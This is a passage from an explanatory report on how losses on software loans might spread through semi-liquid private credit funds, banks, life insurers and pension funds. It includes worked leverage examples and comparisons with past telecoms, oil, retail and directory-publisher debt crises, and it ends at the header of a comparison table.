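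Some funds with little connection to software also limited withdrawals. Stone Ridge met only 11 percent of withdrawal requests at a fund that holds consumer loans, many of them from "buy now, pay later" companies. In Australia, Metrics Credit Partners froze withdrawals from some of its funds after the auditor KPMG declined to sign off the accounts of three related vehicles. KPMG disagreed with several assumptions, including the value of real estate investments. Losses on software loans could contribute to withdrawals from funds that hold no such loans if the losses lead investors to doubt managers' valuations in general.

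### How long a fund can pay without selling loans

A fund can pay departing investors with new investors' money, its own cash, loan repayments or bank credit. Bank credit is the quickest to use, but it leaves the remaining investors with a more indebted fund. Suppose a fund starts with NAV of $100 million and debt of $90 million, a ratio that is about average for perpetual BDCs. It has no new investors, and each quarter it borrows to buy back 5 percent of its shares.

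| $ million, except ratio | NAV | Debt | Debt-to-equity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| After one quarter | 95 | 95 | 1.00 |
| After two quarters | 90.3 | 99.7 | 1.11 |
| After three quarters | 85.7 | 104.3 | 1.22 |
| After four quarters | 81.5 | 108.5 | 1.33 |

The fund's leverage has risen by almost half in a year, even though it still holds $190 million of loans and none of them has lost value. The ratio is now above 1.25, typically the top of the range that BDCs aim for, although it would take nine quarters to exceed the legal cap of 2. If the loans also lost 5 percent of their value during the year, the ratio would be about 1.51.

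The Federal Reserve judged that cash and available bank credit at the ten largest perpetual BDCs, which hold 80 percent of the sector's assets, would cover at least nine months of net withdrawals (withdrawals minus new investors' money) at the 5 percent cap. In the example, nine months of withdrawals total $14.3 million, so a fund that could cover only nine months would have roughly that much cash and unused credit for every $100 million of NAV.

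More worryingly, Fang, Goldstein and Zeng (2026) found in *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* that the funds' cash and the repayments due under their loan contracts would not cover repeated 5 percent withdrawals. They also found that funds had met net withdrawals by selling illiquid loans, borrowing, and postponing payments to investors whose shares they had already agreed to buy. Their sample covers 52 funds, according to The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall*. It also dates the first net outflow to the second quarter, one quarter later than the Federal Reserve does. The dates may differ because funds often pay some weeks after they accept a request.

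Each of these ways of raising cash can hurt the investors who stay. A hurried loan sale may bring a low price, and borrowing makes any later loss larger for each remaining share. Delay can also hurt them, because an investor whose shares the fund has already priced avoids any losses that occur before the payment. Mutual funds have to pay within seven days, Evidence Investor notes. The more investors leave, the stronger the reason for the rest to leave, which economists call strategic complementarity. Evidence Investor reports that Fang and colleagues tested for it with a natural experiment, which uses an outside event to separate cause from coincidence.

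The two findings are compatible because the Federal Reserve counts unused bank credit as money available for withdrawals, while Fang and colleagues treat borrowing as one of the costs of a withdrawal. A fund may well be able to pay departing investors for nine months while giving the remaining investors a growing reason to leave. The Federal Reserve's estimate covers only the largest funds, which may not be able to use all their credit for withdrawals because they have often promised further loans to existing borrowers.

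Early repayments explain much of the remaining difference. The fund in the example has to reduce its debt as its NAV falls to keep its debt-to-equity ratio at 0.90. Over a year it pays $18.5 million to investors and $16.7 million to its own lenders, or about $35 million in total. If borrowers repay a fifth of the $190 million in loans that year, the fund receives $38 million and doesn't have to sell anything, though it has almost nothing left to lend. If they repay only a tenth, it is $16 million short.

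Borrowers often repay loans early, usually because the owner sells the company or finds a cheaper loan. BCRED said in September that repayments and new money had exceeded its share repurchases. But owners have found it harder to sell software companies or refinance their debt since early 2026, so a fund with many software borrowers may receive less in repayments than it expects. New money is no more dependable, since Fang and colleagues found that inflows decline just when outflows rise.

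The large funds have coped with withdrawals so far. BCRED paid investors throughout 2026 and reported in September that it was still well capitalized. That supports the Federal Reserve's judgment about the first nine months or so, but funds would depend far more on loan repayments to meet a second year of capped withdrawals.

### Do caps stop runs or encourage early requests?

In a bank run, the first depositors to arrive get all their money and the last may get nothing, so everyone has a reason to withdraw before the others. A capped fund pays everyone who asks in the same quarter the same fraction of their request. Asking a few days earlier in the quarter therefore doesn't help an investor, though asking a quarter earlier may. Caps slow a run a great deal as a result, and a perpetual BDC can also refuse all withdrawals if its board thinks this is best for the fund, which a bank cannot do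 and stay open.

But withdrawal caps also give investors a reason to request more than they want. If a fund pays half of each request, someone who needs $50,000 has to request $100,000. If many investors do this, total requests rise even though nobody needs more cash, and the fund pays a smaller fraction of each. The published figure may then alarm other investors and lead to more requests. Inflated requests probably contributed to some of the very high percentages in 2026, though nobody has measured by how much.

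Fang and colleagues conclude that withdrawal caps do not eliminate the danger of a run. They find that loan sales, rising leverage and inflated NAVs played an important part in amplifying the withdrawals of 2026. Their finding about NAVs suggests that managers could reduce the danger by marking down doubtful loans promptly. Departing investors would then be paid no more than their shares were worth, which caps cannot ensure. Investors would still have some incentive to leave, because a fund could have to borrow or sell loans to pay those who did.

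The cap also limits how much the funds could have to sell. If every semi-liquid fund paid out 5 percent of NAV each quarter for a year and took in no new money, investors would receive about $45 billion. To keep their leverage the same, the funds would have to reduce their loans by about $79 billion, less than 3 percent of the $2.8 trillion in US private credit and leveraged loans. Loan repayments would cover much of that. Goldman Sachs projected a slower decline of $45 billion to $70 billion in fund assets over two years if individual investors kept withdrawing, according to ABF Journal.

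The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* examined the "amplification channels" that can turn market turmoil into financial instability. Withdrawals from semi-liquid funds would become such a channel if loan sales pushed down prices, lower prices reduced NAVs, and falling NAVs led more investors to leave. Caps on withdrawals weaken this cycle by limiting sales in any one quarter, however many investors ask to leave. The cycle could still strengthen if several funds sold their leveraged loans at the same time, because selling $10 billion within a few weeks would lower prices much more than selling the same amount over a year.

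Withdrawals are more likely to reduce lending over a long period than to cause a fire sale. In May, the Federal Reserve thought that the risks to financial stability from further withdrawal requests were limited and manageable, but that continued withdrawals could make credit costly or hard to find for riskier borrowers. In the example, the fund that used the loan repayments it received to pay investors and reduce its debt had only $3 million left to lend in a year, instead of $38 million. If its bank also cut its credit line, the fund would have to sell loans or stop paying investors.

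## How could losses reach banks, insurers and pension funds?

Banks supply much of the money that private credit funds borrow, and they get repaid before the funds' own investors. Suppose a fund holds $200 million of loans, financed with $100 million from a bank and $100 million from investors. If the loans lose 10 percent of their value, investors lose $20 million and the fund can still repay the bank in full. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than half their value. Even if every borrower defaulted and the fund lost 40 percent on each loan, it would have $120 million left to repay the bank's $100 million.

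### How well the funds' equity protects banks

A fund with more debt gives its bank less protection. Private debt funds have no legal cap on debt like the one for BDCs, but most borrow little. Berg and Lee found that the median fund's assets were 1.04 times its equity at the end of 2024. But the most indebted 5 percent, a group of 104 funds, had $100 billion of assets and only $19 billion of equity, and accounted for almost a quarter of all private debt funds' estimated borrowing. Most of the 104 were small, though three were among the largest funds by assets.

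| Fund's debt-to-equity ratio | Fall in loan values that wipes out the equity | Defaults needed if 40% of each loan is lost | Defaults needed if 70% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Not possible | 71% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| 2 (legal cap for BDCs) | 33% | 83% | 48% |
| 4.3 (most indebted private debt funds) | 19% | 48% | 27% |

*The last two columns give the share of a fund's loans that must default before its bank starts to lose money.*

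A bank could lose money on a highly indebted fund that had lent only to software companies. A 70 percent loss is within the range that Apollo's John Zito suggested for generic software borrowers. But losses on software loans alone could hardly reach a bank that lends to a typical business development company (BDC).

Wells Fargo has said that the funds it lends to would absorb losses of up to about 40 percent of the collateral, on average, before the bank lost anything, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Reports $36.2 Billion Of Private-Credit Exposure*. Software companies account for 17 percent of the collateral, so even if every one of those software loans became worthless, the average cushion would still have more than half its original size. However, a few funds could have far more software loans than the average.

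Banks can also reduce their risk before any borrower defaults. Wells Fargo can adjust the margin on more than 98 percent of these transactions if the collateral's credit performance worsens. *BofA Discloses $20 Billion of Loans to Private-Credit Firms* (Doherty, 2026) reports that Bank of America can also mark down collateral. In March 2026, JPMorgan marked down some software loans that funds had pledged to it, which limited how much the funds could borrow against them, Capital Brief reports.

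These powers protect the bank at the fund's expense. Suppose a fund has pledged $200 million of loans, including $40 million to software companies, and has borrowed the full 60 percent of their value that its bank allows, or $120 million. If the bank marks the software loans down by 20 percent, the most the fund can borrow falls to $115.2 million, and it has to repay $4.8 million or pledge more loans. A semi-liquid fund might also owe departing investors $4 million that quarter, so repaying the bank would more than double the cash it needs. Even though the bank has lost nothing, the fund would have less money to lend to other companies.

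Collateral protects a bank only if it exists and nobody else has a claim on it. First Brands and Tricolor, neither of them a software company, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 amid allegations of fraud. Several of the largest banks were among First Brands' creditors. Bank supervisors later found that some banks were revisiting how they manage collateral on loans to nonbank lenders, according to the Federal Reserve's *Banking System Conditions*.

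### How much banks have lent to the funds

Banks' disclosures give one of the smaller totals for their private credit exposure. JPMorgan reported $50 billion, Wells Fargo $36.2 billion and Citigroup $22 billion, according to The Star's *Wall Street monitors private credit risk as AI disruption, outflows cause concern* (2026). Bank of America's $20 billion brings the total for the four to about $128 billion. But each bank chose its own definition of private credit exposure. Under a broader regulatory category, business credit intermediaries, Wells Fargo had $71 billion of loans and commitments at the end of 2025, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo tops US banks’ financing of private credit*.

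Working from the borrowers' side, Berg and Lee estimated that private debt funds owed between $215 billion and $345 billion at the end of 2024. The range is wide because many funds' gross and net assets differ by more than the borrowing they report. BDCs owed another $195 billion, which brings the total to between $410 billion and $540 billion. Bondholders and other nonbanks lent some of that money.

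In separate data from the largest US banks, Berg and Lee could identify $123 billion of commitments to private credit funds and BDCs, of which the borrowers had drawn $74 billion. The commitments they identified equaled about 8 percent of the banks' core capital of over $1.6 trillion. Total commitments are higher, because many BDCs borrow through separate legal entities whose names do not show the connection.

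Large banks had $2.6 trillion of commitments to nonbank financial institutions at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. About a quarter of that, or $650 billion, was to private equity funds, business development companies and private credit vehicles, 17 percent more than a year earlier. In *Bank Lending to Non-Bank Financial Intermediaries*, Boston Fed researchers Leigh, Levin and Talbi (2026) used new regulatory data covering almost all US banks and found nearly $1.3 trillion of commitments to private equity funds and business credit intermediaries in early 2026. The business credit intermediaries include some collateralized loan obligations and other vehicles with no link to private credit funds.

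| Source | Date | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Lee | End of 2024 | Large US banks' commitments to private credit funds and BDCs they could identify | $123 billion |
| The Star and Doherty | Early 2026 | Four US banks' private credit exposure, by their own definitions | $128 billion |
| Berg and Lee | End of 2024 | Private debt funds' and BDCs' debt to banks and nonbanks | $410–540 billion |
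| Federal Reserve | End of 2025 | Large banks' commitments to private equity, BDCs and private credit | About $650 billion |
| Leigh and colleagues | Early 2026 | US banks' commitments to private equity funds and business credit intermediaries | $1.3 trillion |

Authorities outside the United States have similar difficulty. The Financial Stability Board's members could identify about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, but the board warned that the true figure could be more than twice as large, according to UAO Research.

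No source measures how much of this lending relies on software loans. If software made up 17 percent of the collateral everywhere, as it does at Wells Fargo, software loans would back $70 billion to $92 billion of the lending in Berg and Lee's total. The funds' equity would still absorb the first losses. If a quarter of the software loans defaulted and each lost 40 percent of its value, the software collateral as a whole would lose only a tenth of its value.

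Banks have lost very little on loans to nonbank financial institutions so far. Leigh and colleagues found that about 0.1 percent of these loans were behind on payments or in non-accrual in early 2026, compared with 1.4 percent of banks' ordinary business loans. Banks estimated a 1.3 percent chance that a private credit fund or BDC would default within a year and expected to lose 32 percent of the loan if it did, which implies an expected annual loss of about 0.4 percent. But the delinquency data cover only six quarters, and banks raised their default estimates sharply during the pandemic. JPMorgan's Jeremy Barnum said that a big credit cycle with many more defaults would cause some losses across the system.

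The largest banks are the most exposed. Eight US banks that regulators consider systemically important make 63 percent of all bank loans to nonbank financial institutions. These loans make up 21 percent of the eight banks' own lending, up from 2 percent in 2010, though part of that increase comes from a change in how banks classify loans.

Funds' need for cash could strain banks before losses do. Private equity funds and business credit intermediaries have nearly $500 billion in undrawn credit lines from banks. If many funds drew on these lines at once to pay departing investors or support struggling companies, banks would have to find the money and hold capital against the new loans, which could make them less willing to lend to others. At the end of 2025, banks were increasing their total commitments to private credit, though they had cut some funds' credit lines, according to the Federal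 Reserve's *Funding Risks*.

### Loans to software companies, their owners and CLOs

Banks also lend to software companies directly, often through revolving credit lines that a company can draw on when it needs cash. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put large banks' commitments to the software industry at $191 billion in late 2025, including about $50 billion to companies rated B or lower. These figures also cover data hosting and computer systems design, so some of the borrowers could gain from AI.

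A company in trouble may draw its whole credit line before it defaults, so the total committed is a better guide to a bank's possible loss than the amount already drawn. If the low-rated companies drew the full $50 billion, a quarter of them defaulted and banks lost 40 percent on each defaulted loan, the loss would be $5 billion, or about 0.3 percent of the large banks' core capital. Even if half defaulted and banks lost 70 percent, the loss would be only $17.5 billion, or 1.1 percent of that capital.

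The Chicago Fed's article gives a much larger headline figure, around $450 billion of commitments to "AI-adjacent" companies, but software accounts for less than half of it. The rest is lending to energy and semiconductor companies, which would normally gain from heavy spending on AI. The total therefore does not measure what banks could lose if AI replaced software products.

Large US banks' lending to private equity funds had reached $239 billion by October 2026 (Buttle, 2026, *Large US banks’ lending to private equity funds reaches $239bn*). The risk depends on what backs each loan. Some loans are advances on money the fund's investors have promised to pay, so the bank relies on pension funds and other wealthy institutions for repayment. Others are backed by the value of the companies the fund owns, and these are riskier because the companies' own lenders have to be repaid first.

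One bank might have made three loans connected to the invented company, whose value fell from $900 million to $282 million against $360 million of debt. If the bank had lent the company $10 million on the same terms as its other lenders, it would recover $7.8 million. It would lose nothing on a loan to a typical fund holding part of the company's debt, because the fund's investors would absorb the loss. The private equity fund's stake in the company would be worthless, so a bank that had lent against that stake would have to rely on the private equity fund's other companies for repayment. If those were also software companies, their value could fall at the same time.

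Banks also finance CLOs, usually by lending to them or buying their most senior notes. Suppose $310 million of those notes have first claim on a pool of $500 million in loans. The pool would have to lose 38 percent of its value before the holders lost any principal. The notes' market price could fall before then, however, and a bank that had to sell them could lose money.

### Life insurers

Life insurers take in money they may not have to pay out for decades, so they can hold private loans to maturity. They have steadily added risky and illiquid assets over the past decade, and in 2024 illiquid assets made up about 37 percent of their total assets. That figure includes private placements, leveraged loans, high-yield bonds and CLO notes, so private credit is only part of it. Insurers owned about 11 percent of private debt funds' net assets at the end of 2024 (about $110 billion), and they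 also buy private loans directly. US life insurers had $11.2 trillion in total assets at the end of 2025, though policyholders bear the investment risk on some of them.

A software downturn would do more damage to an insurer whose loans are concentrated in software. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets, $8 billion of capital and $5 billion of software loans. If a quarter of those loans default and the insurer loses 40 percent of their value, it loses $500 million, or about 6 percent of its capital. If it instead had $10 billion of software loans, and half of them defaulted with a 70 percent loss, it would lose $3.5 billion, or about 44 percent of its capital. It would then probably have to raise money or stop selling new policies.

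Insurers have little capital to spare for a loss of that size. Debt and other obligations at the largest US life insurers are high relative to their capital by historical standards, and they remained so in the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report, according to Yicai.

Private ratings can hide how much capital an insurer needs. Regulators require less capital for safer investments and often rely on credit ratings to judge safety. Most private loans have no public rating, so an agency may issue a private one that only the parties involved and the regulator see. Suppose the rules require capital equal to 1% of loans rated A and 5% of loans rated BB. An insurer with $5 billion of A-rated loans would need $50 million of capital, but it should have $250 million if the loans deserve a BB rating. Those who want a rating can often choose the agency, so they have an incentive to look for a generous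 one. Outside analysts cannot easily compare the agency's judgment with their own.

Losses can also reach insurers through their ties to private equity groups. A group whose fund is short of cash can have its own insurer buy some of the fund's loans. If the price is fair, the fund gets cash and the insurer gets an investment it can hold for years. But if the insurer pays $99 million for loans worth only $90 million, it takes on a $9 million loss that belonged to the fund's investors. Regulators can review deals between related companies, but private loans have no market price to check the valuation against. A group that controls both the lender and the software company may also be slow to admit that the company cannot repay.

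Many insurers pass obligations to reinsurers in places such as Bermuda, where capital rules can differ from those in the United States. Suppose a US insurer transfers $10 billion of annuity obligations, along with $10.5 billion of assets to pay for them. If the assets lose 8 percent, they are worth $9.66 billion, $340 million less than the obligations. The reinsurer has to cover the gap from its own capital. If it cannot, the US insurer still owes its policyholders the full amount, although collateral held in trust may reduce its loss. A transfer to a reinsurer in the same corporate group offers less protection, because the group still bears the loss.

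Policyholders can rarely withdraw their money as fast as bank depositors. Many annuities charge an early withdrawal fee that often falls to zero over several years, and some allow no withdrawals once regular payments have begun. A customer who would lose 6 percent by withdrawing has a strong reason to stay unless the insurer seems likely to fail. Withdrawing becomes more attractive after the fee expires, especially if new policies pay higher interest.

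If policyholders withdrew 10 percent of the example insurer's assets, it could probably pay them by selling bonds. But its illiquid assets would rise from 37 to 41 percent of the total, leaving it less able to meet later withdrawals.

Institutional lenders can withdraw their money more quickly. US life insurers had $531 billion of what the Federal Reserve calls nontraditional liabilities at the end of 2025, 15 percent more than a year earlier after adjusting for inflation. These include securities backed by insurers' promises to pay, advances from Federal Home Loan Banks, and short-term borrowing against securities. The total is only about 5 percent of life insurers' assets, but within months some of these lenders could refuse to renew their loans. An insurer with doubtful loans to software companies might then have to sell its better investments to repay the lenders.

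### Pension funds

Pension funds own about 30 percent of private debt funds' net assets, or roughly $300 billion. If a pension fund has 5 percent of its assets in these funds and software losses reduce their value by 8 percent, it loses 0.4 percent of its assets. Its members generally can't withdraw their money on demand, so employers or taxpayers have years to make up the shortfall.

Pension funds have also promised private debt funds about $100 billion that the managers have not yet requested. Income from earlier investments normally helps meet these requests, but that income falls if borrowers default or pay interest in kind. A pension fund might then sell shares and bonds to raise the cash. Berg and Lee note that some very large university endowments faced severe cash shortages for this reason during the 2007–08 financial crisis.

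### Do data center loans offset losses on software?

Private lenders have increasingly financed data centers, and some could present these loans as protection against losses on software. If AI replaces many software products, it will need a lot of computing power, so data center operators should be able to repay their loans. If AI falls short of expectations, data centers may stand empty, but software companies keep their customers.

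Suppose a fund has $40 million of software loans that lose 20 percent of their value if AI succeeds, a loss of $8 million. If the fund instead splits the money equally between software and data center loans, and each group loses 20 percent in its own bad scenario, it loses $4 million whether AI succeeds or fails. That halves the worst loss, but gains on one group do not offset the losses on the other, because a lender to a successful data center gets back only its money with interest, and shareholders get the rest of the profit.

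Both groups could also lose money at the same time. AI might become cheap enough to undercut software companies while new models need less computing power than data center developers expected. The Chicago Fed lists a jump in model efficiency among the events that could reduce demand for chips and energy. It also notes that software companies pay for AI infrastructure, so trouble in software could spread to data centers, chipmakers and energy companies. In either case, a fund that had split its $40 million could lose the full $8 million.

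Borrowing for advanced computing exceeded $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Life insurers, high-yield bond funds, BDCs and other private debt vehicles hold some of the riskier debt and equity. Several of the investors that bear losses on software would therefore also bear losses on data centers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly found that AI's need for outside finance was increasingly linking exposures across markets.

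In a November 2026 report, the Federal Reserve estimated that the largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in financing advanced computing. That equals more than half of the large banks' core capital in 2024, but much of the exposure is to companies that would benefit if AI displaced software. The figure also overlaps with estimates of bank lending to private credit, so adding the two would count some loans twice.

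Some of the strongest technology companies may absorb losses that would otherwise reach these lenders. Seven companies had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these promises do not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. The promises help weaker firms borrow. For example, a chipmaker may guarantee the value of used chips if a borrower defaults. But the guarantees also make many loans depend on the same few companies. If one of those companies could not or would not honor its commitments, lenders to several data centers could take losses at the same time.

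A fund that lends to both software companies and data centers benefits most from that diversification over the several years in which borrowers repay or default, but the fund's own lenders can react within weeks. *Cautious Bank Outlook Weighs on Stocks Despite Strong Earnings* (Gelsi, 2026) reports that banks were already warning about data center debt and about credit risks for 2027. If a large data center borrower failed in 2027, a bank might cut credit to funds that had financed similar borrowers. Those funds would then have less money to help a software company whose loan fell due in 2028, even if disappointment with AI had made that company's customers more likely to stay.

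## What happened when earlier industries with heavy debts were disrupted?

Since 1998, US investors and banks have taken large losses on telecoms companies, oil and gas producers, retail chains and publishers of telephone directories, but none of these losses caused a financial crisis. The directory publishers resemble software companies most. Like software companies, they borrowed against steady income from customers who renewed every year. They then lost those customers to a new technology. Subprime mortgages are the main contrast, because losses on them brought down large financial institutions.

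### Telecoms, 1998 to 2003

Telecoms companies borrowed in the late 1990s to build networks for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. Central Banking's *BoE worries about banks exposure to telecoms* cites estimates that the companies borrowed $410 billion through bonds and loans in a single year.

Share prices peaked in March 2000, but defaults peaked later. *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) reports that the default rate on US high-yield bonds, which are issued by companies with low credit ratings, rose from 5.1 percent in 2000 to 9.8 percent in 2001 and a record 12.8 percent in 2002. Communications companies accounted for more than half of the defaulted amount in both 2001 and 2002.

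Investors recovered an average of only 17.6 percent on the communications bonds that defaulted between 1998 and 2002. The companies owned plenty of cable and equipment, but many failed at once and had similar networks to sell. Altman and Bana also blame the huge supply of defaulted bonds, which far exceeded the money available to the specialist funds that buy them.

By these figures, about $85 billion of communications bonds defaulted in two years and investors lost roughly $71 billion, or more than 9 percent of the $757 billion high-yield market. Yet Altman and Bana describe the market's decline in 2002 as orderly. By comparison, if a quarter of today's software loans defaulted and lenders lost 40 percent on each, the loss would be about 2 percent of US private credit and leveraged loans.

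Other companies found bond finance scarcer and more expensive. New high-yield issues fell by a quarter in 2002, and by September investors wanted yields about 10 percentage points above those on Treasury bonds. A recession and accounting scandals contributed to both changes. The high-yield default rate then dropped to 4.7 percent in 2003, according to *Defaults and Returns in the High Yield Market*.

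Banks had lent to the industry too. US regulators review large shared loans every year and "classify" those with well-defined weaknesses. They classified 4 percent of telecoms and cable commitments in 2001 and 27 percent in 2002, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bank Regulatory Agencies Find Adversely Rated Syndicated Loans Continue to Increase* (2002). Telecoms and cable loans looked mostly healthy a year before the peak, so the low default rate on software loans in 2026 is weak evidence that they are safe.

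The losses fell on many institutions. Across all industries, foreign banks held 46 percent of the amount that examiners rated as outright loss in 2002, while US banks and nonbanks held 27 percent each. Regulators said US banks could absorb the losses because of their earnings and capital. The Bank of England (2001) had made a similar judgment in December 2001, when it listed telecoms among the risks to financial stability. The Federal Reserve (2003) reported that total classified loans had started to fall by 2003.

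### Oil and gas, 2014 to 2016

Oil prices fell sharply from about $100 a barrel in the second half of 2014. The default rate for oil and gas producers peaked at 32.1 percent in August 2016, and the rate for all energy companies reached 19.7 percent the following January, according to i360Gov. Energy companies' debt made up about 19 percent of the high-yield market in March 2016, according to Oil & Gas 360 (2016), and 12.3 percent of large shared bank loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Shared National Credit review finds risk remains high* (2016).

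Oil producers that went bankrupt in 2015 repaid an average of 21 percent of their debts, compared with 58.6 percent in earlier oil bankruptcies, according to Moody's figures in BIIA (2016). High-yield bondholders recovered 6 percent (Energy Voice). The fall in oil prices that pushes a producer into default also lowers the value of its oil fields, even though they are hard assets.

Low bond prices were an early but exaggerated sign of defaults to come. In March 2016, energy bonds with a face value of $71 billion had not defaulted but traded below 50 cents on the dollar. Between then and late November, about $33 billion of energy bonds defaulted, judging by totals in Fitch Ratings' *US HY Default Rate Forecast at 3%; Energy to 3% in 2017* (2016). So more than half of the $71 billion went at least eight months without defaulting, helped by a partial recovery in the oil price. Borrowers may likewise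 eventually repay many of the software loans that trade below 80 cents.

This episode also provides the best evidence on whether losses in one industry reduce lending to others. *How Do Banks Cope with Loss?* (Bidder, Shapiro and Krainer, 2018) studied 28 large US banks. The share of oil and gas loans that were overdue, written off or in non-accrual rose from 0.6 percent in mid-2014 to 10.4 percent in 2016. The average bank's commitments to oil and gas companies equaled about 20 percent of its capital, enough for losses to hurt the bank but not to threaten its survival.

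Banks with more oil loans cut their business lending and mortgages relative to other banks, and bought safer, government-backed mortgage securities. To check that borrowers had not just wanted less credit, the economists looked at companies that borrowed from both kinds of bank, and found that the same company got less from the bank with more oil loans. Lending fell most to companies that had several banks, which suggests they moved their borrowing to a bank with fewer oil losses.

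Companies hurt directly by the oil slump fared worse. *Examining the Financial Accelerator* (Marsh, Sengupta and Rodziewicz, 2024) found that these companies borrowed more at first, but later faced higher rates, smaller loans and fewer renewals. Their spreads rose more than the increase in their own risk would explain, so banks had also become stricter.

### Retail chains, 2015 to 2020

Online shopping took customers away from stores gradually, so the shock has no single date. Retail chains owed about $70 billion in leveraged loans in 2018, judging by figures in ABL Advisor. In the 12 months to April of that year, 8.6 percent of those loans defaulted, compared with 2.7 percent of all leveraged loans. The retail default rate then fell for a while, but it reached 19.2 percent in August 2020, after the pandemic had closed stores, according to Fitch Ratings (2020).

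Energy companies suffered a second slump in the pandemic, and the default rate on their loans reached 19.8 percent in April 2021. Yet the rate for all leveraged loans peaked at 4.5 percent, according to SFNet's *Loan Default Forecast Reduced to 2.5% for 2021, 2.5%-3.5% for 2022* (2021). One reason is that the worst-hit industries were small. Energy made up 3 percent of the market in late 2020, compared with 14 percent for technology, according to SFNet's *U.S. Term Loan Defaults Set for Lowest Monthly Tally Since August* (2020). A 20 percent default rate in energy therefore added about 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The same rate in software, which is 12 to 13 percent of the main index, would add about 2.5 points.

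Many of the failed retailers had no business left to save. Of 55 retail bankruptcies that Fitch examined, 25 (45 percent) ended in liquidation, compared with 13 percent of all US corporate bankruptcies (The Real Deal, *For retailers, bankruptcy more likely to end in liquidation*, 2020). Lenders with the first claim on collateral still usually got all their money back on at least one loan or bond, largely because they could sell the inventory (Fitch Ratings, *Secular Challenges Spur U.S. Retail Bankruptcies*). Unsecured lenders recovered less than 25 percent of what they were owed on average, according to The Business of Fashion.

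Lenders to a software company have no inventory to sell if it defaults. Retailers that survived bankruptcy had a median value of 5.4 times EBITDA (Chain Store Age). At that multiple, the hypothetical software company that lost 15 percent of its revenue would be worth $190 million, and its lenders would recover 53 percent of what they are owed instead of 78 percent.

### Print directories and newspapers, 2006 to 2010

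A plumber who wanted new customers once had little choice but to advertise in the local yellow pages, and most advertisers renewed each year. Lenders considered the directories' income safe enough to support a lot of debt. When the telephone company Verizon spun off its directory business as Idearc in November 2006, the new company started with roughly $9 billion of debt.

Shareholders valued Idearc at about $5.1 billion more than its debts in June 2007, according to its *Form 10-K* (2008). The whole company was therefore worth around $14 billion, so its value had to fall by more than a third before lenders would lose money.

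Idearc (2009) reported that its revenue fell by 6.8 percent in 2008, to just under $3 billion, while EBITDA before one-off charges fell by 16.2 percent, to $1.27 billion. Internet revenue grew by $15 million, but print revenue fell by $230 million. A software company with a promising AI product could face the same problem if the new product brings in much less revenue than the one it replaces.

Idearc never ran out of money to pay its interest. Its EBITDA was still about twice its net interest expense, a better ratio than the 1.5 that KBRA found for the median mid-sized borrower in late 2025. It also made a net profit of $183 million. But its debt was more than seven times its EBITDA, and repaying it from free cash flow of $307 million a year would have taken about 30 years. In October 2008 it drew almost all of its $250 million credit line. It then expected to breach its leverage covenant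 within months, and its auditor's doubts about its survival put it in breach of another covenant.

Idearc filed for bankruptcy in March 2009, seven years before its bonds were due. It emerged on December 31 as SuperMedia, with $2.75 billion of debt, according to the company. Creditors later sued Verizon, arguing that Verizon's spin-off of the company had left it insolvent from the start, the American Bankruptcy Institute reports. Investors valued Idearc's shares at $5.1 billion in 2007, which suggests that few people saw the danger.

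A small drop in revenue could do so much damage because it changed how long investors expected the income to last. Consider a company with EBITDA of $100 million that will produce $70 million of cash next year, and investors who want a 10 percent return. If the cash grows by 3 percent a year, the company is worth $1 billion, or $70 million / (0.10 − 0.03). If it shrinks by 15 percent a year, the company is worth $280 million, or $70 million / (0.10 + 0.15). Next year's cash is the same in both cases, but in the second, a lender owed $600 million would recover less than half of it.

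R.H. Donnelley, another large directory publisher, missed a $55 million interest payment in April 2009 and filed for bankruptcy in May, according to International Business Times' *R.H. Donnelley files for bankruptcy, says no to DIP*. Figures in WhatTheyThink's *R.H. Donnelley Files for Bankruptcy to Reduce Debt* imply that it owed about $9.8 billion, nearly ten times its EBITDA. Its bankruptcy plan cut the debt to $3.4 billion and gave the company's shares to its bondholders.

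How much creditors recovered depended almost entirely on who had the first claim. Auctions that settled insurance contracts on RH Donnelley's debt valued its secured loans at 78 percent of face value and its unsecured bonds at less than 5 percent, according to *RH Donnelley LCDSs settle in line with analyst expectations*. Two subsidiaries' loans had values similar to those of the secured loans.

Private credit lenders often make one large loan in place of separate senior and junior debt, so neither the senior nor the junior price shows well what they would recover. At the auction prices, all of R.H. Donnelley's debt was worth about 34 percent of face value, or 3.3 times EBITDA. A single lender that had lent it 5 times EBITDA would have recovered about 66 percent of the loan, and one that had lent 6 times EBITDA would have recovered about 55 percent. These prices date from a financial crisis,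 so they may be too low.

The recession also hurt the publishers, and R.H. Donnelley blamed both the economy and the internet, according to Courthouse News. The later bankruptcies are better evidence of technology's effect because the economy was growing when they happened. The two companies' successors merged in 2013 through a second pair of bankruptcies, according to Cleary Gottlieb, and the merged company, Dex Media, filed for bankruptcy again in 2016.

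Senior lenders recovered an estimated 73 to 82 percent in Dex Media's 2016 bankruptcy, while holders of about $300 million of unsecured notes got $5 million and some warrants (Milbank, 2016). The two publishers had left their first bankruptcies with a combined debt of about $6.2 billion. By 2016 they owed $2.4 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Dex Media Reaches Deal with Lenders for Third Bankruptcy Filing*. They had probably repaid much of the difference with cash their shrinking directories still produced. Lenders to a declining software company could also collect a good deal this way, if the owner does not spend the cash on a failed attempt to revive the business.

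Newspapers lost advertising to the internet in the same years. Tribune, which owned the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*, filed for bankruptcy in December 2008 with about $13 billion of debt, a year after a buyout that relied heavily on debt.

### The episodes side by side

| | Telecoms | Oil and gas, 2014–16 | Retail chains | Directories | Software in 2026 |
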